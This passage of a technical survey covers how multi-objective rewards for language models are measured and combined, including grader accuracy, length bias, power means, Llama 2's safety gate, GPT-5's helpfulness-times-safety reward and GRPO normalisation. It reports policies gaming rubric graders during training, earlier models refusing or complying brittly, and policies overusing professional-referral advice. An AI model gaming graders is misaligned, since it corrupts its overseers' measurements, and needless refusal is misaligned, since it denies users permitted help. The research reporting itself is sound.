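The safety labels supply the zero point that the harm scale lacked. Dai and colleagues imagine a borderline response with a cost of 0. They treat every response labelled harmful as more harmful than this one and every response labelled harmless as less harmful, so training pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. The cost model put 95.62 per cent of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first of three rounds and about 85 per cent in the later rounds. It ranked pairs correctly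 about 75 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues also require raters to judge single responses as harmful or not, because enforcing a safety threshold in training depends on checking whether a policy meets it.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that comparing two harmless responses forces a higher cost on one of them. The higher cost need not be a mistake, since costs of −3 and −1 would satisfy both the comparison and the labels, which only require harmless responses to have costs below zero. But one model has to fit both the comparisons and the labels, and a comparison can push a harmless response's cost above zero.

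### Ratings and rubrics

Raters can also score each answer directly, say from 1 to 5. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that converting such ratings into comparisons loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Ratings have a zero and a unit, but these vary from rater to rater. Sunkavalli (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026) had 12 language models grade Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), yet the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on average. Replacing a model with its successor shifted scores by up to 133 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of that size could lower policy B's harmlessness score from 0.60 to 0.47, below the 0.50 threshold, even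 though B had not changed. Calibrating each model on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove.

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria, with positive weights for qualities and negative weights for faults, and a language model decides whether each criterion applies to the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* computes the score by ignoring the minus signs, adding the weights of the qualities present and the faults avoided, and dividing by the total weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for mentioning side effects and −2 for false reassurance. An answer that names the drug, omits the side effects and offers no false reassurance scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. This is one number for the whole list, so a designer who wants one score per objective has to sort the criteria by objective and compute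 a fraction for each group.

Grading is easiest when the rubric contains the right answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to exam questions. Removing the detailed criteria while keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer too raised scores and reduced the share of score variation that reflected real differences between answers from 0.89 to 0.63. The study had no human graders, and most requests to a chat assistant have no official answer.

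### How accurate the graders are

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 decisions about whether a piece of AI-generated work met a criterion. The best models were about as accurate as the human annotators, though the researchers had first removed criteria that were ambiguous or a matter of taste. Accuracy also varied with the kind of criterion. On the work of coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 per cent for criteria about planning but 72.1 per cent for those about tool use. The same grader can therefore measure some objectives more reliably than others.

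*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models could choose the better of two answers on a single criterion, using prompts with images. On open-ended tasks, the best model averaged 69.7 per cent per criterion but was right on every criterion for only 32.8 per cent of prompts. Independent errors would give about the same figure, since each prompt had just over three criteria on average. The whole reward vector is therefore correct much less often than any one entry. Current graders probably do better on ordinary pairs, because the models date from 2025 and the test left out pairs on which three strong judges all agreed.

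Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how often automated judges exactly matched human ratings. On one set of assistant replies, the best of three language-model judges matched the human rating 54.6 per cent of the time, while always guessing the same rating matched it 60.0 per cent of the time. A classifier built for such decisions reached 63.1 per cent. Exact matching is a severe test, because a judge who always rates one level too low fails it even though they rank the replies perfectly.

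| Source | Decision | Best result (%) | For comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Does a research report meet a criterion? | 94.7 | 94.5 (human annotators) |
| Peng and colleagues | Does a coding agent's work meet a criterion? | 89.4 | 90.5 (human annotators) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Which open-ended answer is better on one criterion? | 69.7 | 50 (guessing) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Which reasoning answer is better on one criterion? | 80.9 | 50 (guessing) |
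| Rao and Callison-Burch | What exact rating does a reply deserve? | 63.1 | 60.0 (constant guess) |

Repeating a judgement reduces noise but not bias. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2 per cent of criteria. Different graders can agree much less often. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) found that panels of small models and panels of leading models reached the same verdict on 83.7 per cent of criteria on average.

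A grader can also become less accurate once a policy trains against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria before training. During training, GPT-4o-mini marked new criteria as met, but the share of these gains that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39 per cent early on to 65 per cent. In 36 per cent of the errors across all the experiments, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, so splitting such criteria might help.

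### Automatic checks and counts

Programs can check some objectives without a judge, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running a test suite on a piece of code. These checks are consistent and take little compute, but they cover only some prompts, and a test suite can miss faults that its writers did not anticipate.

Even cost, which seems the easiest objective to measure, requires a designer to decide what to count. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their judges the same 5,003 pairs of answers and criteria, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about a fifth as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash but took more than six times as long. The choice between them depends on whether the designer cares more about the bill or about keeping users waiting. A token count only approximates either one.

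### Examples with missing labels

When scores come from different sources, few training examples have all of them. Wang and colleagues used eight datasets to train a reward model with 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. One dataset, UltraFeedback, rates only five qualities, so its examples have no labels for most of the outputs.

The model uses a fixed language model to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of these numbers, and training chooses the weights that bring the outputs closest to the ratings. A loss that counts only the available labels is

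loss = Σ mₖ(predictionₖ − ratingₖ)² ÷ Σ mₖ

where mₖ is 1 if the example has a rating for objective k and 0 otherwise. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses the same kind of mask in a model that predicts a distribution of ratings. Suppose an answer has ratings of 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity but none for honesty, and the model predicts 3, 2 and 5. The loss is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, whatever the model predicts for honesty. Filling the gap with a zero would instead teach the model that unrated answers are dishonest.

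Ignoring missing labels is safe only if, among answers the model cannot distinguish, those with a label are no better or worse than those without. Suppose raters skip claims they cannot check. They rate 60 answers out of 100 and find 90 per cent of them honest, but only half of the other 40 are honest. So the true rate is 74 per cent, although the labelled answers give 90. The model can correct for this only if it can distinguish the uncheckable claims and was trained on enough labelled examples like them. Similarly, if developers collect safety ratings only for dangerous prompts, the model has to extrapolate to score a recipe for harmlessness.

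Rubric grading relies on a comparable assumption. By default, the grading software described in *Autorubric* (2026) skips any criterion that the grader cannot assess and leaves it out of the denominator. If an answer meets three of four equally weighted criteria and a fifth is skipped, it scores 0.75, the same as if it had earned 0.75 on the fifth.

### When scores share their errors

Two measurements are worth less than two if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose k measurements of the same quantity have errors of equal variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Their average then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k. The number of independent measurements that would be equally precise is

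n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones and two judges to about 1.4. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge.

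Using a different kind of judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident errors, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent.

Errors can also spread from one objective to another when a single judge scores them all. In the halo effect, a general impression of an answer influences every score. Sunkavalli halved this effect by asking for each score in a separate request, and found no credible evidence that the effect was worse in models than in trained human raters. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges separated four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. But the judges grouped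 the qualities differently from the experts. One judge's scores for coherence and fluency tended to rise and fall together, while the experts' did not, so scores can be distinct without each one tracking the quality it is named after.

The best-known shared error is a preference for longer answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), annotators in several preference collections tended to choose the longer response. It also cites a rubric experiment in which 90.2 per cent of the weight was on criteria that required something to be present, and longer answers met more of these criteria. Wang and colleagues found that most of their 19 objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. They corrected each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. This also removes credit for answers that are better because they are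 longer, and the correlation may return when training produces responses unlike those in the dataset.

The bias is not universal, since Lin found no preference for length among graders with a rubric. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), all the reward models tested preferred the longer option on a task about ethical scenarios, but adjusting for length changed their accuracy by no more than 0.03. But the options were nearly equal in length, so the result is weak evidence about answers that differ by hundreds of words.

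Such a bias adds up across objectives. Of the three assistants, policy A averages 800 tokens per answer and policy C 400, and each has helpfulness and harmlessness scores that total 1.20. Suppose the grader adds 0.02 to both scores for every 100 tokens. A then gains 0.08 on C in each score. A designer who adds the two scores will see A ahead by 0.16, entirely because its answers are longer.

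## Combining the measured objectives into one reward

A designer has to combine the scores for each response into one number before the training loop can use them, even if the scores are accurate. The combining rule determines which trade-off training optimizes for, and similar-looking rules can lead to different policies.

### Weighted sums

The most common rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the three chat assistants score:

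- A: 0.30 + 0.60w
- B: 0.60 − 0.05w
- C: 0.90 − 0.60w

C has the highest score if w is below 0.5, and A if w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, A and C tie at 0.60, while B has 0.575. B doesn't win at any weight, because a coin toss between A and C matches or beats it on every measured objective. The coin toss's weighted sum is therefore at least as high as B's. Since that sum is the average of A's and C's, at least one of them must also score as high as B or higher. Giving token count a weight as well doesn't change this.

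A graph with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other shows the same thing. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an available policy. A's and C's scores each add up to 1.20, while B's add up to 1.15, so B lies slightly behind the straight line through A and C. Whatever the weights, the moving line therefore passes B before it reaches the last of A and C. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave region of the Pareto frontier, where the frontier bends inwards.

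Mixing policies removes the inward bends, because the achievable set then contains every weighted average of its members. Each point on the frontier now maximises some weighted sum, but other points may tie with it. At w = 0.5, A, C and all their mixtures score 0.60, so the reward does not favour a balanced mixture over either extreme. At w = 0.51, the optimum is pure A. Even a policy beyond the line between A and C can be optimal for only a narrow range of weights. If B had scored 0.60 on helpfulness and 0.65 on harmlessness, it would win only for w between about 0.45 and 0.54.

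Designers sometimes choose a weight to meet a requirement. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training agents that search for information before they answer. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. The reward adds 0.25 times a second score, also from 0 to 1, for progress in finding the right material. This bonus cannot exceed 0.25, so an entirely correct answer always outranks an entirely wrong one. However, a partly correct answer can still outrank a more correct one. For example, an F1 of 0.50 with full retrieval progress earns 0.75, while an F1 of 0.70 with none earns 0.70. The researchers therefore tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts to see how each affected the rankings before training with the combined reward.

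Weighted sums can also save a great deal of training. Xiong and Singh (2025) note in *Projection Optimization* that nearly all earlier work on aligning language models with several objectives used weighted sums. They also describe a shortcut that Shi and colleagues found in 2024. Suppose a developer has already trained one optimal policy per objective, each with the same reference model and KL penalty. The optimal policy for a weighted sum then gives each response a probability proportional to the product of the separate policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective's weight. If the helpfulness policy makes response A nine times as likely as response B, and the harmlessness policy makes B four times as likely as A, then equal weights make A √(9 × ¼) = 1.5 times as likely as B. The developer can change the weights without retraining. This works because the optimal policy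 depends on the exponential of the reward, and exponentials turn sums into products, so the shortcut isn't available with other rules for combining scores.

### Products, minimums and power means

A weighted sum trades helpfulness against harmlessness at a fixed rate, so enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Multiplying the scores makes a low score harder to offset. B has the highest product of helpfulness and harmlessness, 0.33 against 0.27 for both A and C. It also has the highest minimum score, 0.55 against 0.30 for the other two.

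Sums, products and minimums all belong to one family, the weighted power means:

M = (Σ αᵢ rᵢ^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

Here rᵢ, the score on objective i, must be positive, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Setting p = 1 gives the weighted sum. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks policies the same way as the plain product. As p falls towards −∞, the formula approaches the minimum. Xiong and Singh take this family of formulas from social choice theory, the study of how to combine the interests of several people, where it follows from axioms such as symmetry and independence from the unit of measurement.

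The exponent p controls how quickly the exchange rate changes as one score falls below the other. With equal weights, a small gain in harmlessness raises the reward (helpfulness ÷ harmlessness)^(1 − p) times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. For policy A, helpfulness ÷ harmlessness is 3.

| p | Rule | A and C | B | Value of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
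| 1 | arithmetic mean | 0.600 | 0.575 | 1 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 0.520 | 0.574 | 3 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.450 | 0.574 | 9 |
| −∞ | minimum | 0.300 | 0.550 | unlimited |

B overtakes A and C once p falls below about 0.68, so a designer who wants B does not have to use the minimum. The minimum has the drawback of rewarding only improvements to the lowest score. If training raised B's harmlessness from 0.60 to 0.95 and left its helpfulness at 0.55, the reward would stay the same.

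### Scoring each response or scoring the averages

The coin toss between A and C averages 0.60 on both objectives. The product of these averages is 0.36 and their minimum is 0.60, so the coin toss beats B under both rules. But if every answer scores exactly its policy's average, half of the answers have a harmlessness of 0.30 and the other half have a helpfulness of 0.30. A designer who then applies each rule to every answer and averages the results gets only 0.27 for the product and 0.30 for the minimum.

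| Policy | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.575 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Coin toss, combining the averages | 0.600 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Coin toss, combining the scores of each answer | 0.600 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The order of averaging and combining makes no difference to a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Under the other two rules, whether B wins depends on the order. Combining the averages suits a designer who cares about total harm, while combining each answer's scores before averaging suits one who cares about what each user gets.

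The average product also can't be calculated from the average scores alone. Suppose half of a policy's answers score 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, while the other half score 0.1 and 1.0. Its averages are 0.55 and 0.60, the same as B's. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so the average product is 0.15, less than half the 0.33 that B earns if all its answers are alike. The designer therefore needs the scores for each answer to rank policies by average product.

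The training loop scores each response separately, so it is natural to combine the scores for each response. Xiong and Singh start this way, taking a power mean of one response's scores. They then switch to a power mean of the policy's average scores, each reduced by a KL penalty. They can optimise this second version through a sequence of weighted sums, but it is a different goal from the first when the exponent p is below 1.

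### Zeros and units

Arbitrary features of a scale can change which option wins, and which features matter depends on whether the scores are added or multiplied. In a weighted sum, adding a constant to all the helpfulness scores changes every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, but doubling them has the same effect as doubling their weight, which can change the ranking. In a product, doubling one objective's scores doubles every result and leaves the ranking unchanged, but moving the scale's zero can reverse the ranking.

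Token count shows how easily this happens. To include it in a product, the designer has to turn it into a score that rises as answers get shorter, such as the unused share of a token budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, A, B and C score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying by helpfulness and harmlessness gives 0.054 for A, 0.132 for B and 0.162 for C, so C wins. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the products are 0.162, 0.231 and 0.216, so B wins. C beats B when the budget is below 1,500 tokens and loses to B when it is above, yet the designer might have picked the budget without much thought.

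Reward models trained on comparisons make the problem worse because their scores have no natural zero. Xiong and Singh set a zero by assuming a known baseline policy whose average score on every objective equals a constant that someone still has to choose.

### Rescaling with a log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the zero a meaning. For each prompt and objective they choose a reference response, and they count a response as good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. They then train on the sum of the logarithms:

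u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref)

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, u is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on every objective. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, each response's probability under the optimal policy is its reference probability times this chance, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A developer could get the same distribution by sampling responses from the reference model and keeping each one with a probability equal to its chance of being good on every objective.

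Taking the logarithm of the product does not change which of two responses has the higher reward, but it does change how strongly training favours that response. For example, suppose one response has a product of 0.33 and another, helpful but very harmful, has a product of 0.009. With β = 1, training on the product itself multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by e^(0.33 − 0.009), or about 1.4, while training on the logarithm multiplies them by 0.33 ÷ 0.009, or about 37.

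Wang and colleagues compare the transformed reward with a plain sum using two responses, one balanced and one lopsided. Raters would prefer the balanced response to the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two properties. They would prefer the lopsided response to the reference 45 per cent of the time on one property and 99 per cent on the other. Measured from the reference, the raw Bradley–Terry scores are 2.2 and 2.2 for the balanced response and −0.2 and 4.6 for the lopsided one. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so the sum favours neither response. The probability of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so with β = 1 the transformed reward raises the odds of the balanced response relative to the lopsided one by a factor of 1.8.

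The transformation also limits the reward for excelling on a single objective. An extra point of raw score raises the transformed score by roughly the probability that a rater would still prefer the reference, which is close to 1 for poor responses and close to 0 for very good ones. Suppose raters prefer one response to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. Training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the second response rather than the first by about ten, although few people would notice the difference in quality and the reward model probably cannot detect it reliably. Training on the transformed scores raises those odds by about 1 per cent.

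Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then used them to train a version of Google's PaLM 2. A larger model judged how often responses beat the starting policy's median response on both objectives. The transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores across the range of KL divergences they tested. Far from the starting policy, performance with the raw sum declined, while the transformed sum kept its advantage. In related runs on a single objective, policies trained on raw scores overused lists and advice to see a professional such as a therapist or lawyer. The transformation greatly reduced both. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

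The test leans in the method's favour because it counts a success only when both scores are high, which is what the method aims for. The larger judge was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes. The independence assumption can also fail, for instance through the halo effect. If two judgements are each favourable 90 per cent of the time and always agree, the chance that both are favourable is 0.90, whereas the formula gives 0.81.

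This method has no weights, but the choice of references affects the balance between objectives much as weights would. A response quickly exceeds a low reference and then gains little reward for further improvement, so training concentrates on the other objective. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used a score that only 15 per cent of the starting policy's responses would beat. When they trained on both objectives, they lowered the helpfulness reference to a score that a quarter of responses would beat.

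### Gates and products in released models

A gate counts one score only if another reaches a threshold. For example, if the reward equals the helpfulness score for answers with a harmlessness score of at least 0.50 and zero for the rest, A gets 0, B gets 0.55 and C gets 0.30. A gate applies to each response separately, whereas minimum standards enforced with Lagrange multipliers usually apply to averages.

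*Llama 2* (2023) documents an early gate in a widely used model. Meta had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and developers had tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The reward was

safety score, if the prompt has a tag or the safety score is below 0.15
helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then applied the logit function, log(R ÷ (1 − R)), to the result and standardised the output to balance it with the KL penalty.

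If all answers scored their policy's average, this rule would favour A on untagged prompts, because a harmlessness of 0.30 is above the threshold and only helpfulness then counts. On tagged prompts it would favour C. The rule therefore rewards a policy that behaves like C when a prompt looks dangerous and like A otherwise, but it depends heavily on the tags and the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45 per cent of all unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, each of those would have received its full helpfulness score.

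Near the threshold, the formula can also give an unsafe response that fails the gate a higher reward than a useless response that passes it. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. A rule that gave every failing response a lower reward than any passing one would avoid this.

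OpenAI used a product for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The result was brittle. OpenAI's model o3 gave full technical details in reply to a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The new reward depends on what the answer contains:

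reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy, 1 for full compliance, and in between for borderline violations. Because the two scores are multiplied, a more serious violation removes more of the reward, whereas a safety score limited to 0 or 1 would either leave the other score unchanged or reduce the reward to 0.

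Simply multiplying safety by helpfulness works poorly for requests that no safe answer can satisfy. A bare refusal would be safe but have a helpfulness near 0, so it would earn about as little reward as a dangerous answer, and training would do little to favor it. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by defining helpfulness so that an answer can score highly either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal well and offering safe alternatives. The model can therefore earn a high reward without giving dangerous details.

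Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the new version's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the other's 30 per cent, with the rest ties. The new version's failures were also less serious, and reviewers rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. Automated grading found a slight loss of safety on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

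These results support the new version as a whole more than they support multiplying the two scores. The new version also learned from different example answers, and none of the reported comparisons tested the product against a weighted sum of the same two scores.

### Rewards that rise with every objective

Neth pointed out that a proxy can include everything the designer cares about and still weight it wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people's utility U rises with each of several attributes. The agent maximises a reward V, which Cross and colleagues call a *tradeoff proxy*. V also rises with each attribute but may trade them off at different rates from U.

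The theorem assumes that the set of possible attribute combinations is bounded. It states that, for any level η below the highest utility, some tradeoff proxy eventually drives expected utility to η or lower if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has utility η or lower. The proxy must do this for every optimiser and every starting point as optimising power grows without limit. A reward that rises with every objective can therefore lead to the worst point on the frontier.

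One half of the proof shows that the optimum always lies on the frontier. If V were highest at a point off the frontier, we could raise some attribute without lowering another, and that would raise V further. The other half shows that for any frontier point s*, some reward is highest there and nowhere else. The smallest of the differences sᵢ − sᵢ* almost works as this reward. It is zero at s* and negative at every other possible point, because each of those is worse than s* on at least one attribute. But V must rise with every attribute, and raising an attribute whose difference isn't the smallest leaves this function unchanged. Cross and colleagues construct a slightly modified version that does rise with every attribute and, among the possible points, is still highest only at s*.

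Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its reward rises with the number of meals served and with customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean happier customers but fewer meals. Every efficient way of spending the budget is optimal for some reward of this kind, including the one that maximises meals and gives up satisfaction entirely. Requiring both attributes to count therefore doesn't guarantee the compromise the owners may have hoped for.

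The theorem proves only that such a reward exists. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one, which would require a probability distribution over the rewards that might result. They add that utility can fall to the lowest level in the entire possible set only if that set has an unusual shape. Otherwise, reaching the frontier at least rules out the worst outcomes.

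How wrong the exchange rate has to be to do serious damage depends on the shape of the frontier. On a rounded frontier, small errors matter little. The frontier in the recommendation service of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is rounded, and utility there is at best 20. If the reward includes all four attributes but gives revenue double weight, the optimum is about 7.6 for revenue and 3.8 for each of the others, and utility is 18.9. If revenue counts a hundred times as much as each of the others, utility falls to 10.3, below the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out diversity and well-being. On the straight edge between A and C, however, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the optimum from one end to the other.

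### Whether one number can express every goal

All these rules produce a single number. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that a single number is always enough, but researchers disagree about whether it is. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They remark in passing that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

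Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It learned to balance attack against defence and influence against territory according to how much each contributed to winning, although nobody had told it what each was worth. Where a measurable outcome determines how much everything else matters, listing separate objectives may only introduce mistakes. A chat assistant has no final score that determines how much helpfulness is worth a given risk of harm.

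In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues make a correct point about concave regions, but it applies only to weighted sums, not to single numbers in general. The product is also a single number, and it favours B. Their example of lexicographic ordering, in which a designer puts safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties, is a harder case. If both scores can take any value between 0 and 1, no single number can represent this ordering. Each level of safety would need its own interval of numbers to distinguish levels of helpfulness, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of safety than fractions. A single number can represent the ordering if safety scores come in fixed steps. With steps of 0.01, a weight on helpfulness just below 0.01 keeps safety first, though it leaves only a weak signal for training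 helpfulness.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over everything that might happen. They prove that a reward of the standard kind exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

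- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not go round in circles.
- *Independence*: preferring X to Y means also preferring a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Minimum standards for averages can violate independence. Suppose a designer choosing among the three assistants wants the most helpful policy whose average harmlessness is at least 0.50. The designer prefers B to A because only B meets this standard. An equal mixture of B and C averages 0.425 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness, while an equal mixture of A and C averages 0.60 on both. The designer's preference reverses because both mixtures meet the standard and the one with A is more helpful.

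Continuity also fails. Running A two-thirds of the time and C one-third gives a policy with a helpfulness of 0.70 and a harmlessness of exactly 0.50, and this policy is better than B. Adding any more of A lowers harmlessness below the standard and makes the result unacceptable, so no mixture of this policy with A is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues give similar examples.

If the designer multiplies averages in the same example, B beats A by 0.33 to 0.27, but when each is mixed with C, A's mixture beats B's by 0.36 to about 0.32. This reversal cannot occur if the designer multiplies the scores of each answer and then averages the products, because the result is an expected value. A designer can therefore use one scalar reward to ask that each answer be both helpful and harmless, but generally not to ask that the averages be balanced.

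Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on one's view of the axioms. Someone who accepts independence as a requirement of rationality will call the designer with the minimum standard confused. But a hospital that caps its average infection rate has a goal that makes sense, and it may well accept a riskier procedure once safer ones have lowered the average. Bowling and colleagues decline to call the hypothesis simply true or false.

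The fifth axiom requires that a given step scale the strength of preference between any two continuations by the same factor. This allows the reward to depend only on the latest step, which makes it a *Markov* reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward, and gives efficient algorithms to test whether a particular task has one. In an example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent passes through two situations, has the same two actions available in each, and must choose a different one each time. If each step's reward counts equally, the two acceptable sequences together earn as much as the two unacceptable ones, so at least one acceptable sequence earns no more than an unacceptable one. A reward that takes the earlier action into account solves the problem. A reward model that reads a whole response before scoring it already has this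 information.

Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that a suitable scalar is hard to find, even where one exists. They think people can specify several objectives more easily than one number that captures them all, and they doubt anyone will get the trade-offs right on the first attempt. An agent that receives only the total reward cannot determine which objective caused a change in it. If its designers later decide safety should count for more, it has to learn again from the new totals. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adjust almost at once, and its designers can check which trade-off led to a bad decision.

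## Training on several rewards at once

The training algorithm converts the rewards into updates to the policy, and this conversion can make an objective count for more or less than the weight the designer gave it.

One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt, perhaps 4 or 16, and compares them with each other. Each response gets an *advantage*:

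advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, and the larger the advantage, the stronger the effect. With several objectives, the reward is usually a weighted sum.

### How GRPO changes the weights

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that GRPO discards useful information when rewards are added together, because a response that is better in two ways can get no larger advantage than one that is better in one. Their example has two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and two responses in each group. In one group, the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are (0, 1). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages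 of (−0.71, 0.71). In another group, the first response again earns neither reward but the second earns both, so the totals are (0, 2). The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same.

The division can also cancel weights. If both responses are wrong and only the second is short, the totals are (0, w), where w is the weight on length. The advantages are (−0.71, 0.71) for any positive w, so cutting the weight from 1 to 0.1 doesn't change them. On hard problems, where every response may be wrong, training therefore favors brevity just as strongly whatever positive weight the designer chose.

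Conflicts between objectives have a similar effect. If the three responses in a group score like assistants A, B and C on helpfulness and harmlessness, their totals with equal weights are 1.20, 1.15 and 1.20. The standard deviation is only 0.029, so GRPO turns the gap of 0.05 into advantages of 0.58, −1.15 and 0.58, which push strongly against the balanced response, B.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) explain in *CorrGRPO* that the size of GRPO's advantages depends on how the objectives correlate. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the total reward within a group of responses. The variance of that total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so GRPO shrinks the advantages when objectives tend to rise together and enlarges them when objectives conflict. All responses in a group share the same divisor, so the division changes how strongly GRPO updates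 on one prompt compared with another but leaves the objectives' relative weights within a group as the designer set them.

Those weights still depend on the rewards' units. In an example from Hu and colleagues, three rewards have equal weights, but one varies over a larger range and accounts for 91 per cent of the sum of variances and covariances, so it largely determines which responses training favours.

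### Normalising each reward separately

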